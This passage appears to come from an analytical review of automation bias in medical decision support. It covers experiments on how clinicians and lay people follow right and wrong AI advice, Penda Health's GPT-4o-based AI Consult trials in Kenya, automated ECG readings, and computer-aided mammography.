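The losses look larger than the gains partly because participants were right about 70% of the time on their own, so they had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. If their unaided accuracy was the same on the photographs the system got right and those it got wrong, wrong advice with a written explanation turned about 30% of their right answers into wrong ones, and right advice with an explanation corrected about 44% of their wrong ones. With the prediction alone, the figures were 21% and 28%. The explanations increased both rates by roughly half, so lay people again followed both right and wrong advice more often instead of judging it better.

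In the same study, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph without a list of options. Wrong suggestions barely changed their accuracy. The 320 medical students given the same task were more deferential than the physicians. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced users the explanation may become part of the evidence.

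But the physicians had few right diagnoses for wrong advice to overturn. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Together they saw about 380 wrong suggestions, so if they would have been right on 11.5% of those photographs, only about 44 right diagnoses were at risk. They also left much of the right advice unused. With AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right about a third of the time, although the system was right about four times in five. The physicians followed the system less than the students did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the results don't clearly show that the physicians were better at recognizing wrong advice.

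Xu and colleagues also report that "deferential" participants, those who were right only when the AI was right, had been less accurate on their own. This is partly true by definition, because a physician who would have misdiagnosed the two or three relevant photographs without the AI's wrong advice counts as deferential even if she ignored it.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article by Zewe, reports that clinicians did best with the AI's prediction and no explanation. Their accuracy rose about 8 points more with the prediction alone than with the language model's written explanations, but a gap of that size could be due to chance. The written explanations had one clear benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better with them than without AI (a correlation of 0.49 against 0.08). A doctor who knows when she is unsure can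 ask a colleague or order another test. This benefit may depend on timing, since physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw the written explanations before judging the case themselves.

### Confidence levels and second looks

A confidence level should be lower when the advice is more likely to be wrong, so in principle it lets users tell right advice from wrong. Accuracy ratings improved physicians' scores in the follow-up to the Pakistani trial of wrong ChatGPT diagnoses. In a review of earlier experiments, Mishra and colleagues report that the effect of showing such information depends on users' knowledge of the subject and how they rate their own ability.

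Confidence labels can also hinder users. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) tried marking a system's suggestions as "Certain" or "Uncertain" for professional video annotators. Screen recordings and comments showed that the labels complicated the work and confused the annotators, so the researchers dropped them before the main experiment. The annotators had little use for the system's estimate of its own certainty because they could see whether a suggestion was right. A doctor who cannot check a finding as easily has more reason to want that estimate.

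A prompt can instead make the user take a second look, and its effect depends on which choice it makes harder. One approach, cognitive forcing, requires users to think more before they accept advice. Mishra and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces over-reliance but requires more effort from users. Some prescribing systems, by contrast, require doctors to justify overriding a warning. Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025), in *SimClinician*, cite studies in which such prompts reduced inappropriate prescribing. But having to justify every override also makes it harder to reject a false warning, and too many interruptions lead to alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings unread.

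Cenacchi and colleagues tested a confirmation step on computer-simulated psychologists. Across 480,000 simulated decisions, the step raised acceptance of the AI's assessments by 23%. Their program turned an override into an acceptance whenever the simulated psychologist's inclination to override was weak. The increase therefore follows largely from that rule and is not evidence of how real psychologists would behave.

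### An AI devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against an answer whether or not the answer is right. If an expert is right 90% of the time and an AI devil's advocate objects to all her judgements, 90% of its objections are wrong. She may learn to discount them because she knows they are automatic, but then she will probably also discount the 10% that are right.

Mishra and colleagues review the closest experimental evidence, which comes from studies of second opinions. When a second AI opinion disagreed with the first, people relied less on the first whether it was right or wrong. With panels of AI advisers, people relied too much on unanimous advice and hesitated when the advice differed widely. By the test used here, disagreement among advisers made people more sceptical in general without making them better at spotting errors. Experiments on reliance mostly use lay participants,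 so experts may react differently.

Two findings in the same review are more encouraging. Inconsistencies within a single explanation made people rely less on wrong answers specifically, presumably because they revealed a fault in that case. In another experiment, people who gave their opinion on each aspect of a decision and then discussed any conflicts with the system relied on it more appropriately than people who saw conventional explanations. An objection to a specific step in the expert's reasoning may therefore be more useful than a routine counter-argument. The system in the trial by Everett and colleagues criticised physicians' diagnoses one by one, but it also offered its own diagnoses, so the trial's results cannot separate the effect of the criticism.

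### Staying silent when unsure

If people cannot reliably spot wrong advice, the system could withhold the advice most likely to be wrong. Computer scientists call this selective prediction, or deferral when the system explicitly leaves the decision to the human. Researchers have mostly evaluated it in simulations, which assume that a person who receives no advice on a case decides as she would if the system did not exist.

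Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues tested that assumption on wildlife-conservation data in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021). They found that people judged much more accurately when they learned that the system was deferring to them but did not see its prediction.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 259 hospital clinicians, mostly physicians but also nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these, and decided on treatment for each possible cause. After three cases without AI, half the clinicians saw the AI's score from 0 to 100 for every disease. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of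 the scores the researchers chose to withhold. The table covers only the diseases for which the AI's prediction was wrong or, in about one case in nine, right but withheld anyway.

| What clinicians saw | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's score | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

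Deferral eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but did not reduce the increase in missed ones. Overall accuracy under deferral was not reliably lower than without AI, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Untreated pneumonia or heart failure can be more dangerous than an unnecessary drug, so deferral as tested here would not have helped a hospital mainly concerned with missed treatments.

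Before they could continue, clinicians had to confirm that a deferral did not mean the disease was absent, but some may still have read it that way. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the diseases with visible scores came to mind more easily and seemed more likely causes. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, people saw either the whole prediction or none of it, so no remaining advice could distract them from what the system had left out.

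Deferral would probably work less well in practice, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to identify and withhold every wrong prediction, which no real system can do. Even so, physicians regained only 2 of the 10 points of accuracy they had lost when shown wrong scores, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants regained 13 of 18.

Familiarity with decision support may help. Among clinicians who had used it before, the share of treatments missed was 2 percentage points higher under deferral than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among the rest. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to compare such groups formally.

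### Zealous and restrained advice

Xu, Lien and Höllerer tested the opposite policy, in which a system makes suggestions even when its confidence is very low. Their participants were 78 professional data annotators, who had to mark every face in short videos so that software could blur the faces. A single missed face can reveal someone's identity. One group worked without AI. A second group received suggestions from a "restrained" system, which kept only faces that a detector had scored at 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The third group's "zealous" system kept everything above 0.01, then removed duplicates and very brief detections.

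Annotators took an average of 1.05 hours per 30-second video without AI, 0.91 hours with the restrained system and 0.73 hours with the zealous one. Those using the zealous system also found a larger share of the faces than those using the restrained one. On a combined measure that also penalises false boxes, the zealous system alone scored lower than the restrained one (90.9% against 93.4%), but its users corrected more errors, and the two assisted groups scored almost the same (96.8% and 96.9%).

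Zeal helped because the annotators could correct a false suggestion with far less work than a missing one. Two clicks removed a false box from the whole video, while a missed face had to be drawn and then adjusted through many frames. Anyone can also easily see whether a box contains a face, so a false suggestion seldom misleads. The harmful switch rate in the break-even formula is then close to zero, which leaves only the attention spent on checking. If checking a false box is 2% as bad as missing a face, and annotators accept every correct box, the system should make any suggestion that is more than 2% likely to be right. With the endoscopists' switch rates, equal stakes and the same attention spent on checking, a suggestion would need to be about 48% likely to be right.

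Some of the time saved may come from better design rather than from zeal, because the researchers designed the zealous system after watching annotators at work, while the restrained one used tracking software made for fully automatic use. The annotators also saw the boxes before making any judgement, so the system was not contradicting them. An expert who has already committed to an answer may react differently.

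When the researchers took the AI away after two to three weeks, the annotators who had used the restrained system worked more slowly than the other two groups and found fewer faces than those who had used the zealous system. Xu, Lien and Höllerer suspect that these annotators had come to accept the restrained system's incomplete marking as good enough.

Some medical warnings are almost as easy to check as a box around a face. A doctor can compare an allergy alert with the patient's record in seconds, whereas ruling out a suspicious shadow on a scan may take a second scan or a biopsy. But the medical students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues could have looked up all the false warnings, and they usually followed them anyway.

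## Field studies of a clinic system that speaks only when it sees an error

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes independently after three years of medical training and a supervised year of practice. The officers type their notes into an electronic record, and a program called AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The program interrupts the officer only if the model reports a serious problem. Researchers have studied the program in tens of thousands of visits by real patients.

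The first version, introduced in 2024, gave advice only when an officer pressed a button. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) found that officers used this version in 47% of consultations over three months. An officer who doesn't suspect a mistake has little reason to press the button. In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that checks every visit.

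### Green, yellow and red

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the new version works. The record has separate fields for the patient's complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. When the officer finishes a field and clicks elsewhere, the program sends the model the record so far, with a summary of local guidelines and examples of good and bad entries. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

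- Green means no concern, and the officer sees only a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a risk to the patient's safety. A pop-up appears, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing.

After acknowledging a red alert, the officer can still leave the decision unchanged. If she changes it, the model checks the record again and may return a different colour.

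In one visit, an officer prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole to a toddler with diarrhoea, although the stool test had found no parasites. A red alert advised against the drug, and the officer took it off the prescription. In another visit, an officer diagnosed tonsillitis in a two-year-old, and a red alert flagged anaemia that she had overlooked in the blood test. Other red alerts only flag a missing temperature or pulse. The published counts combine all three kinds, although only the first contradicts the officer's judgement.

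Yellow alerts can matter too. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert about his heart rate led the officer to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. A bell takes almost no attention unless the officer opens it, so under the break-even formula the system can use it for concerns too uncertain to justify a pop-up.

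### Setting the thresholds

Penda controlled the alert colours through the wording of the model's instructions and examples, without a numerical cutoff for its confidence. In early tests, details missing from the patient's history triggered red alerts too often. Korom and colleagues considered the requests for these details reasonable, but officers would have had to write far more detailed histories than was usual in the clinics. Penda relaxed the threshold for history and kept red alerts for missing vital signs.

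Other alerts called for tests that the clinics didn't offer. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), some also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. Penda corrected these alerts to prevent alert fatigue. An alert that nobody can act on has a helpful switch rate of zero, so even a correct one only takes up attention.

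The timing of an objection also affects whether anyone acts on it. Penda first considered checking the record only when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Some officers also wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect the medicine. Penda moved the checks earlier in the visit and coached officers to type as they worked. The program had also become slow once many officers were using it at the same time, so Penda sped it up, bringing the average reply time to under three seconds.

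Officers using AI Consult therefore write down their judgement before they see the model's opinion, but they usually see that opinion before telling anyone what they decided. The trials in which physicians judged first did not test the difference between writing down a judgement and announcing it, because no patient was waiting for an answer.

### Fewer errors in 2025

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the program ran in "shadow mode", storing its alerts without showing them, so the researchers could compare the alerts in both groups. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although their figures for the two groups add up to 39,579.

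A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had AI Consult, looked for errors in the notes of 5,666 randomly selected visits. In March and April, after officers had had a month to get used to the program, those with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). They also made 32% fewer errors in taking histories and 10% fewer in ordering tests.

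These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, AI Consult prevented one diagnostic error in about 18 visits and one treatment error in about 14. This implies that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from UCSF CODEX, a centre for diagnostic research in San Francisco, warns that unusually high initial error rates and an unconventional way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the results.

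The physicians on the panel often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement would usually hide a difference between the groups instead of creating one. A more serious concern is that the panel saw only the notes, and officers with AI Consult wrote longer ones. Some of their care may have looked better because they recorded more of it.

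If the error rates are roughly right, these officers had much more to gain from being contradicted than most specialists would. In the earlier example of an expert who errs in 5% of cases, about a third of the system's objections were right. If the same system checked clinicians who err in 35% of cases, 83% of its objections would be right.

### How many alerts remained unresolved

Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning the model's last check of at least one part of the record was still red. At first this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so officers who could see the alerts were acting on few of them. It later fell to 20% among officers with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

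The share of visits with an initial red alert also fell among officers with AI Consult, from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. By the end, officers with AI Consult were therefore resolving the red alerts in at least 15 of every 35 visits that began with one. Korom and colleagues take the fall in initial alerts as a sign that officers had learned to avoid common mistakes. The officers may also have learned which details their notes needed to avoid an alert.

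Korom and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to Penda's efforts to encourage officers to use the program. Co-workers coached the officers, and managers told each officer how her share of visits left in red compared with everyone else's. During the first month, before these efforts began, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been due to chance. But Penda was also fixing the program's speed and alerts during that month, so the study cannot show how much the coaching contributed.

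Ranking officers this way penalizes those who correctly reject false alerts. Among the officers who left the fewest alerts unresolved (the 10th percentile), the share of visits left in red fell from 20% to zero. An officer can reach zero only if every alert is correct, she gives in to the false ones, or she adds enough to her notes for the model to withdraw them. One officer complained of red alerts for injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

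The panel's ratings indicate roughly how often a red alert coincided with a real error. The table shows the share of visits with an error in each part of the record, by the colour of the model's last check. It includes the hidden alerts from shadow mode.

| Last colour | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment | Error in tests ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
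| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

For diagnosis and treatment, errors were most common after red and least common after green. But the panel found no error in more than half of the diagnoses left in red. In some of these cases, the officer had presumably been right to reject the alert. The panel's inconsistency would also make the error rates for the three colours look more alike than they were. For tests, the colour did not predict whether the officer had ordered the right ones.

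Green ticks were also unreliable. One in five diagnoses and one in three treatments with a green tick contained an error. Penda had added the tick because officers were waiting to see whether an alert would appear, but an officer who takes it as confirmation may stop checking and make an omission error.

The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. Eight days later, 3.8% of the AI Consult patients who answered a follow-up call were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients' behavior after a visit can also be a misleading measure of good treatment. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). Patients may be less satisfied when an officer correctly withholds an antibiotic than when an officer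 prescribes one unnecessarily.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and Penda's reviewers found none in which the program's advice had caused harm. Two patients died, and the model had produced red alerts for both. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose officer was in the group that could not see the alerts. The other was a baby with low oxygen, treated during the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen. Such reports are more likely to reveal missed warnings than cases where an alert led an officer to abandon a better plan, because staff may never notice that the earlier plan was better.

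### The 2026 trial

OpenAI funded the 2025 study, and its employees helped to analyse the results. A later trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, had different funding and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians. Between April and July 2025, 103 clinical officers worked with or without AI Consult, depending on random assignment. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but played no part in the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

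The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned hospital transfer, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result is compatible with anything from a substantial benefit to a small harm.

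The AI Consult group had more treatment failures but lower adjusted odds of failure. The researchers assigned officers at random but not patients, and the two groups of patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 24 saw one without it. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at the clinics where more officers had AI Consult, the unadjusted comparison would make the program look worse than it was. The adjustment is reasonable, but the apparent benefit depends on it, since the odds ratio would be about 1.08 without it.

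The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 individual clinics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the statistical model pulled each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

The trial was too small to settle the question. Its designers planned to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, a large effect to expect from a program that comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. Some officers in the group without AI Consult had probably used it in the 2025 study, which ended four days before the trial began. If they had learned from it, the two groups would have become more alike.

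The differences were clearer in the notes of 2,000 visits, where the odds of a better rating from the panel were about 70% higher with AI Consult for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents that the model cost to run. But the trial found no improvement in several decisions, including whether officers used antibiotics correctly for fever and whether they diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay seen in 2025 had almost disappeared.

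### What officers did after a red alert

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged the advice safe and appropriate in 918, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate in 42. A flow diagram by Agweyu and colleagues shows what the officers did next.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 918 | 180 | 532 | 206 |
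| Neutral | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | 9 | 16 | 17 |

Officers followed 78% of the safe advice at least partly, compared with 60% of the unsafe advice. Chance would seldom produce a gap that large, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But they fully followed similar shares of each, 20% of the safe alerts and 21% of the unsafe ones. Of the 11 alerts that the panel put in its worst category, officers followed 3 fully and 2 partly.

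In total, officers at least partly followed 712 safe alerts and 25 unsafe ones, a ratio of about 28 to 1. The harm would cancel out the benefit if following an unsafe alert did, on average, about 28 times as much harm as following a safe one did good. That is possible if most of the safe advice was trivial, such as a reminder to record a temperature, and some of the unsafe advice was dangerous.

Neither the trial nor the 2025 study counted how often the officer had been right before the alert, so the 60% is not a harmful switch rate. Officers who partly followed unsafe advice may also have followed only the harmless part.

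For the same reason, the 918 safe alerts were not necessarily true contradictions, because advice can be safe and appropriate even if the officer's original decision was acceptable. If officers accept 78% of true contradictions and 60% of false ones, and accepting a false one does as much harm as accepting a true one does good, the system should object when it is at least 43% likely to be right, ignoring the demand on officers' attention. Red alerts are far above that threshold if the officer was wrong in 92% of those cases, but barely above it if she was wrong in only 46%, the share of diagnoses left in red in 2025 that contained errors. At 46%, even a small allowance for officers' attention would make the alerts not worthwhile.

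The panel judged the officers' responses much more harshly than the advice. It considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. In 487 of those, the officer followed the advice only partly, so the most common fault was doing less than the alert recommended. The panel also considered 214 of the 232 responses in which the officer did not follow the advice unjustified, which suggests that officers rejected many good alerts.

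The panel's opinion of the officers' responses also seems to have depended heavily on whether it thought the advice was safe. It approved of 180 responses in which officers fully followed the advice, and officers fully followed 180 safe alerts. It approved of 18 refusals, and officers refused 17 unsafe alerts. The diagram does not show both judgements for each alert, so these matches could be partly coincidental. If they are not, the panel treated almost every refusal of safe advice as a mistake, and the 716 adds little independent evidence about how well the officers reasoned. Officers may also have had good reasons that they never wrote down.

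The system in these studies used GPT-4o, and OpenAI noted in 2025 that models had improved rapidly since the release Penda used. A newer model would probably raise fewer false alerts, but officers who came to trust it might follow a larger share of the false alerts it still raised.

### Harmful advice from the older version

The safety paper by Agweyu and colleagues appears to show that officers are worse at rejecting bad advice than the trial suggests. The paper covers the 2024 version, which gave several paragraphs of advice on request. Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits and judged almost all of the advice consistent with local guidelines, but found invented or inaccurate content in 3.4% of the responses. In one, the model read "FGC", a local abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision.

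The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%) and considered 37 of them a major concern. In 67 of the 115 visits (58%), at least some of the harmful content appeared in the officer's final notes. Officers used the model's advice to reduce a risk in their original notes in 118 visits, which the researchers put at 22% of the cases where beneficial advice was available. They conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. Penda's follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

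The 22% counts only cases in which the officer changed the notes and the change reduced a risk, whereas the 58% counts harmful content in the final notes, some of which may have been there from the start. The researchers checked the cases of major concern and found that many were matters of judgement. In most, the model had left something out or endorsed a wrong test or treatment that the officer had already written down.

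An officer who ignored the model in such a case would still count as having adopted its harmful advice, while one who ignored good advice would count as having rejected it. Officers changed nothing in response to the model in 62% of visits, so this way of counting would make them seem to favor harmful advice even if they paid no attention to its quality.

Some of the harmful switches were real. In one visit, an officer followed a harmful recommendation and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic. But in another, the officer rejected unsafe advice, made the correct diagnosis and referred the patient. In many of the cases of major concern, the model agreed with an officer who was wrong. A system that contradicted officers more readily might have prevented some of these cases.

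## Records from hospitals and clinics that use automated readings and alerts

For decades, hospitals and clinics have used simpler decision-support programs that interpret electrocardiograms, mark suspicious areas on mammograms and warn about prescriptions. Records of their use cover many more patients than any experiment and show real consequences, such as unnecessary drugs and biopsies. But the records seldom show what a clinician thought before she saw the program's output, so an uncorrected program error does not prove that she abandoned a correct judgement.

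### Electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and most modern ECG machines print a suggested diagnosis. One such diagnosis is atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Doctors often prescribe anticoagulants for atrial fibrillation and the related atrial flutter. These drugs prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding.

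*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) covers the ECGs on which software reported either atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter at 31 Swedish primary care centres over about six months. Experts re-read all 988 and found that 89 of the diagnoses were false. The software was wrong in 7% of its fibrillation diagnoses and 34% of its flutter diagnoses.

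The physician's reading was recorded for 77 of the 89 patients. Physicians had corrected the software in 41 cases and accepted its diagnosis in 36 (47%). Twelve patients started anticoagulants they did not need. None of them had a major bleed, but this is weak reassurance. At the usual rate of about 3 to 4 major bleeds per 100 patients a year, a group of 12 would have only one every two or three years.

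The 36 uncorrected errors may not all be harmful switches, because the physicians might have made some of them without the software. In an earlier randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues, which Lindow and colleagues describe, hospital residents read ECGs with and without the computer's diagnosis. When the computer was wrong, the residents were right 48% of the time with its diagnosis and 57% without it. When it was right, they were right 68% of the time with it and 53% without it. If the Swedish physicians would also have been right 57% of the time on their own, they would have read 44 of the 77 ECGs correctly, only three more than they did, and most of the 36 errors would have happened anyway. The residents read different ECGs, though, so the software could have caused many more than three of the errors. In another experiment that Lindow and colleagues cite, only 24% of physicians corrected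 the computer's wrong rhythm diagnosis in one simulated case, and only 10% did in another.

Physicians in two hospital studies left 24% and 15% of false diagnoses uncorrected, lower shares than in Swedish primary care. Lindow and colleagues point out that primary care demands such broad knowledge that nobody can expect its physicians to be expert ECG readers. In nine of the Swedish cases, the physician asked a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time. The researchers therefore suggest that the clinics supervising anticoagulant treatment should have skilled readers recheck the ECGs.

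The Swedish study could measure only one kind of harm because it left out ECGs on which the software had missed fibrillation. It also did not estimate how many of the 899 correct diagnoses the physicians would have missed without the software.

*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared the automated and final reports of 159,630 ECGs from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. It counted every change physicians made, whether or not the change was correct. Physicians changed 31.3% of the reports. They deleted "anterior infarct", a sign of damage from a heart attack, from 45% of the reports that contained it. They also added findings that the software had left out, most often a prolonged QT interval, a delay in the heart's electrical recovery.

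Physicians changed 42% of reports in 2011–12 and 18% in 2023. Chiu and colleagues suggest that better software may explain the fall, much of which coincided with newer versions. But the rate would also fall if physicians checked less carefully, and comparing the texts cannot separate the two explanations because nobody established whether the software or the physician was right. In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025), cardiologists found errors in about 39% of 526 automated readings. Those readings came from a different machine and from patients with cardiovascular complaints, so they do not show how many errors the physicians in Los Angeles overlooked.

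The 31.3% is also not a typical rate for the hospital, because half the sample came from eight physicians who read unusually many ECGs, and the researchers left out physicians who changed almost every report. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 25% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 42%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28%. The least experienced accepted the machine's text most often, which is consistent with automation bias, but the rate of changes did not rise steadily with experience.

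### The first mammography aids

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection for mammography in 1998. These programs made nearly 2,000 false marks for every mark that pointed to a cancer. Radiologists dismissed almost all the marks, but the few they followed changed the results. Seven of 43 facilities in three American states introduced such a program between 1998 and 2002.

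| Result at the seven facilities | Before the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled for more tests | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Share of cancers detected | 80.4% | 84.0% |

Chance could explain the changes in cancer detection but not the rises in recalls and biopsies. Only 156 women with cancer had a mammogram read with the program, so it could have had a benefit that was too small to detect. On the most natural reading of the figures, there were about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer detected. The changes did not fade during the study, so there was no sign that radiologists were learning to ignore more of the false marks.

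Use of the programs spread quickly after Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, raised its payment for them in 2002. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. With a program, radiologists correctly cleared 91.6% of women who didn't have cancer, compared with 91.4% when they worked without a program, so the excess of false alarms had disappeared. But there was still no benefit, since radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way, and found 85.3% of all cancers with a program and 87.3% without.

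The 107 radiologists who read images both with and without the program found 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. They may have taken an unmarked image as reassurance, as some readers seem to have done in laboratory studies. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup analysis. The radiologists also used the program at some sites and not at others, so differences between the sites could have contributed to the gap.

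Radiologists kept using the programs despite these results. A telephone survey in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* found the programs in 92.3% of American digital mammography practices in 2016.

### Disagreement in current breast screening

Current AI programs disagree with clinicians far less often than earlier ones. In the German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), the radiologist judged each mammogram first. If she found nothing suspicious but the AI system rated the images highly suspicious, an alert marked the area and prompted her to reconsider. The study is therefore a rare case in which routine records include the radiologist's first judgement, the AI's disagreement and her response.

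Among 260,739 women whose radiologists used the system, it showed 2,233 such alerts, fewer than one per 100 women. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them (48%). After discussion with colleagues, they recalled 541 of these women, 204 of whom had cancer. The alerts contributed to 337 recalls of women without cancer, or fewer than two for each cancer found. The second radiologist might have found some of the 204 cancers anyway, so this ratio is not directly comparable with the 157 recalls per additional cancer for the older programs.

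At least 9% of the alerts were true contradictions (204 of 2,233), and some that radiologists rejected may also have been true. In the earlier break-even example, where missing a cancer does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary biopsy, an objection is worthwhile if it is more than 7% likely to be right. By that standard these alerts were justified, although more than half may have been false. They also took time, as radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on mammograms the system rated highly suspicious and 30 seconds on those it left unclassified, though part of the difference probably reflects harder images.

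Overall, radiologists who used the system found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who did not, and recalled slightly fewer women. These figures adjust for differences between the groups, but radiologists chose when to use the system, so the comparison provides weaker evidence than a randomised trial would.

The system also labelled the least suspicious mammograms "normal", which could have led radiologists to dismiss cancers they would otherwise have found. It computed the label for every woman but showed it only to radiologists using the AI viewer. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 "normal" mammograms in the AI group and 25 among 107,164 in the other group. At the other group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group, so the label may have led them to miss up to 16 cancers. That difference is borderline statistically significant. Radiologists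 also recalled about the same share of these women in both groups (1.2% and 1.1%), which is evidence against the label having made them ignore their own suspicions.

In other programmes, the AI system works as an additional reader, and a panel of radiologists makes the decision on every mammogram that any reader flags. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) reports how a panel treated flags from two radiologists and an AI system in a trial with 54,991 women.

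| Who flagged the mammogram | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The panel recalled women about a third as often when only the AI system had flagged them as when only one radiologist had, yet it found more cancers among them, 19 compared with 9. The panel seems to have trusted the AI system too little and its colleagues too much. The claim that it trusted its colleagues too much is easier to defend, because when both radiologists flagged a mammogram and the AI system did not, the panel recalled 360 women and found 9 cancers.

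The panel may have picked out the most suspicious AI flags, so the high cancer rate among the 86 women does not prove that it should have recalled many more. The rate among the other 1,800 could be very low. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, provide a rough test, because their German panel recalled a much larger share. It reviewed 861 cases that only the AI system had flagged, recalled 149 women (17%) and found 10 cancers. That is 1.2% of the AI-only flags, compared with 1.0% in the ScreenTrustCAD trial. The German panel recalled nearly four times as large a share but found hardly any more cancer per flag. The two programmes screened different populations and the numbers of cancers are small, so this only hints that the stricter panel missed little.

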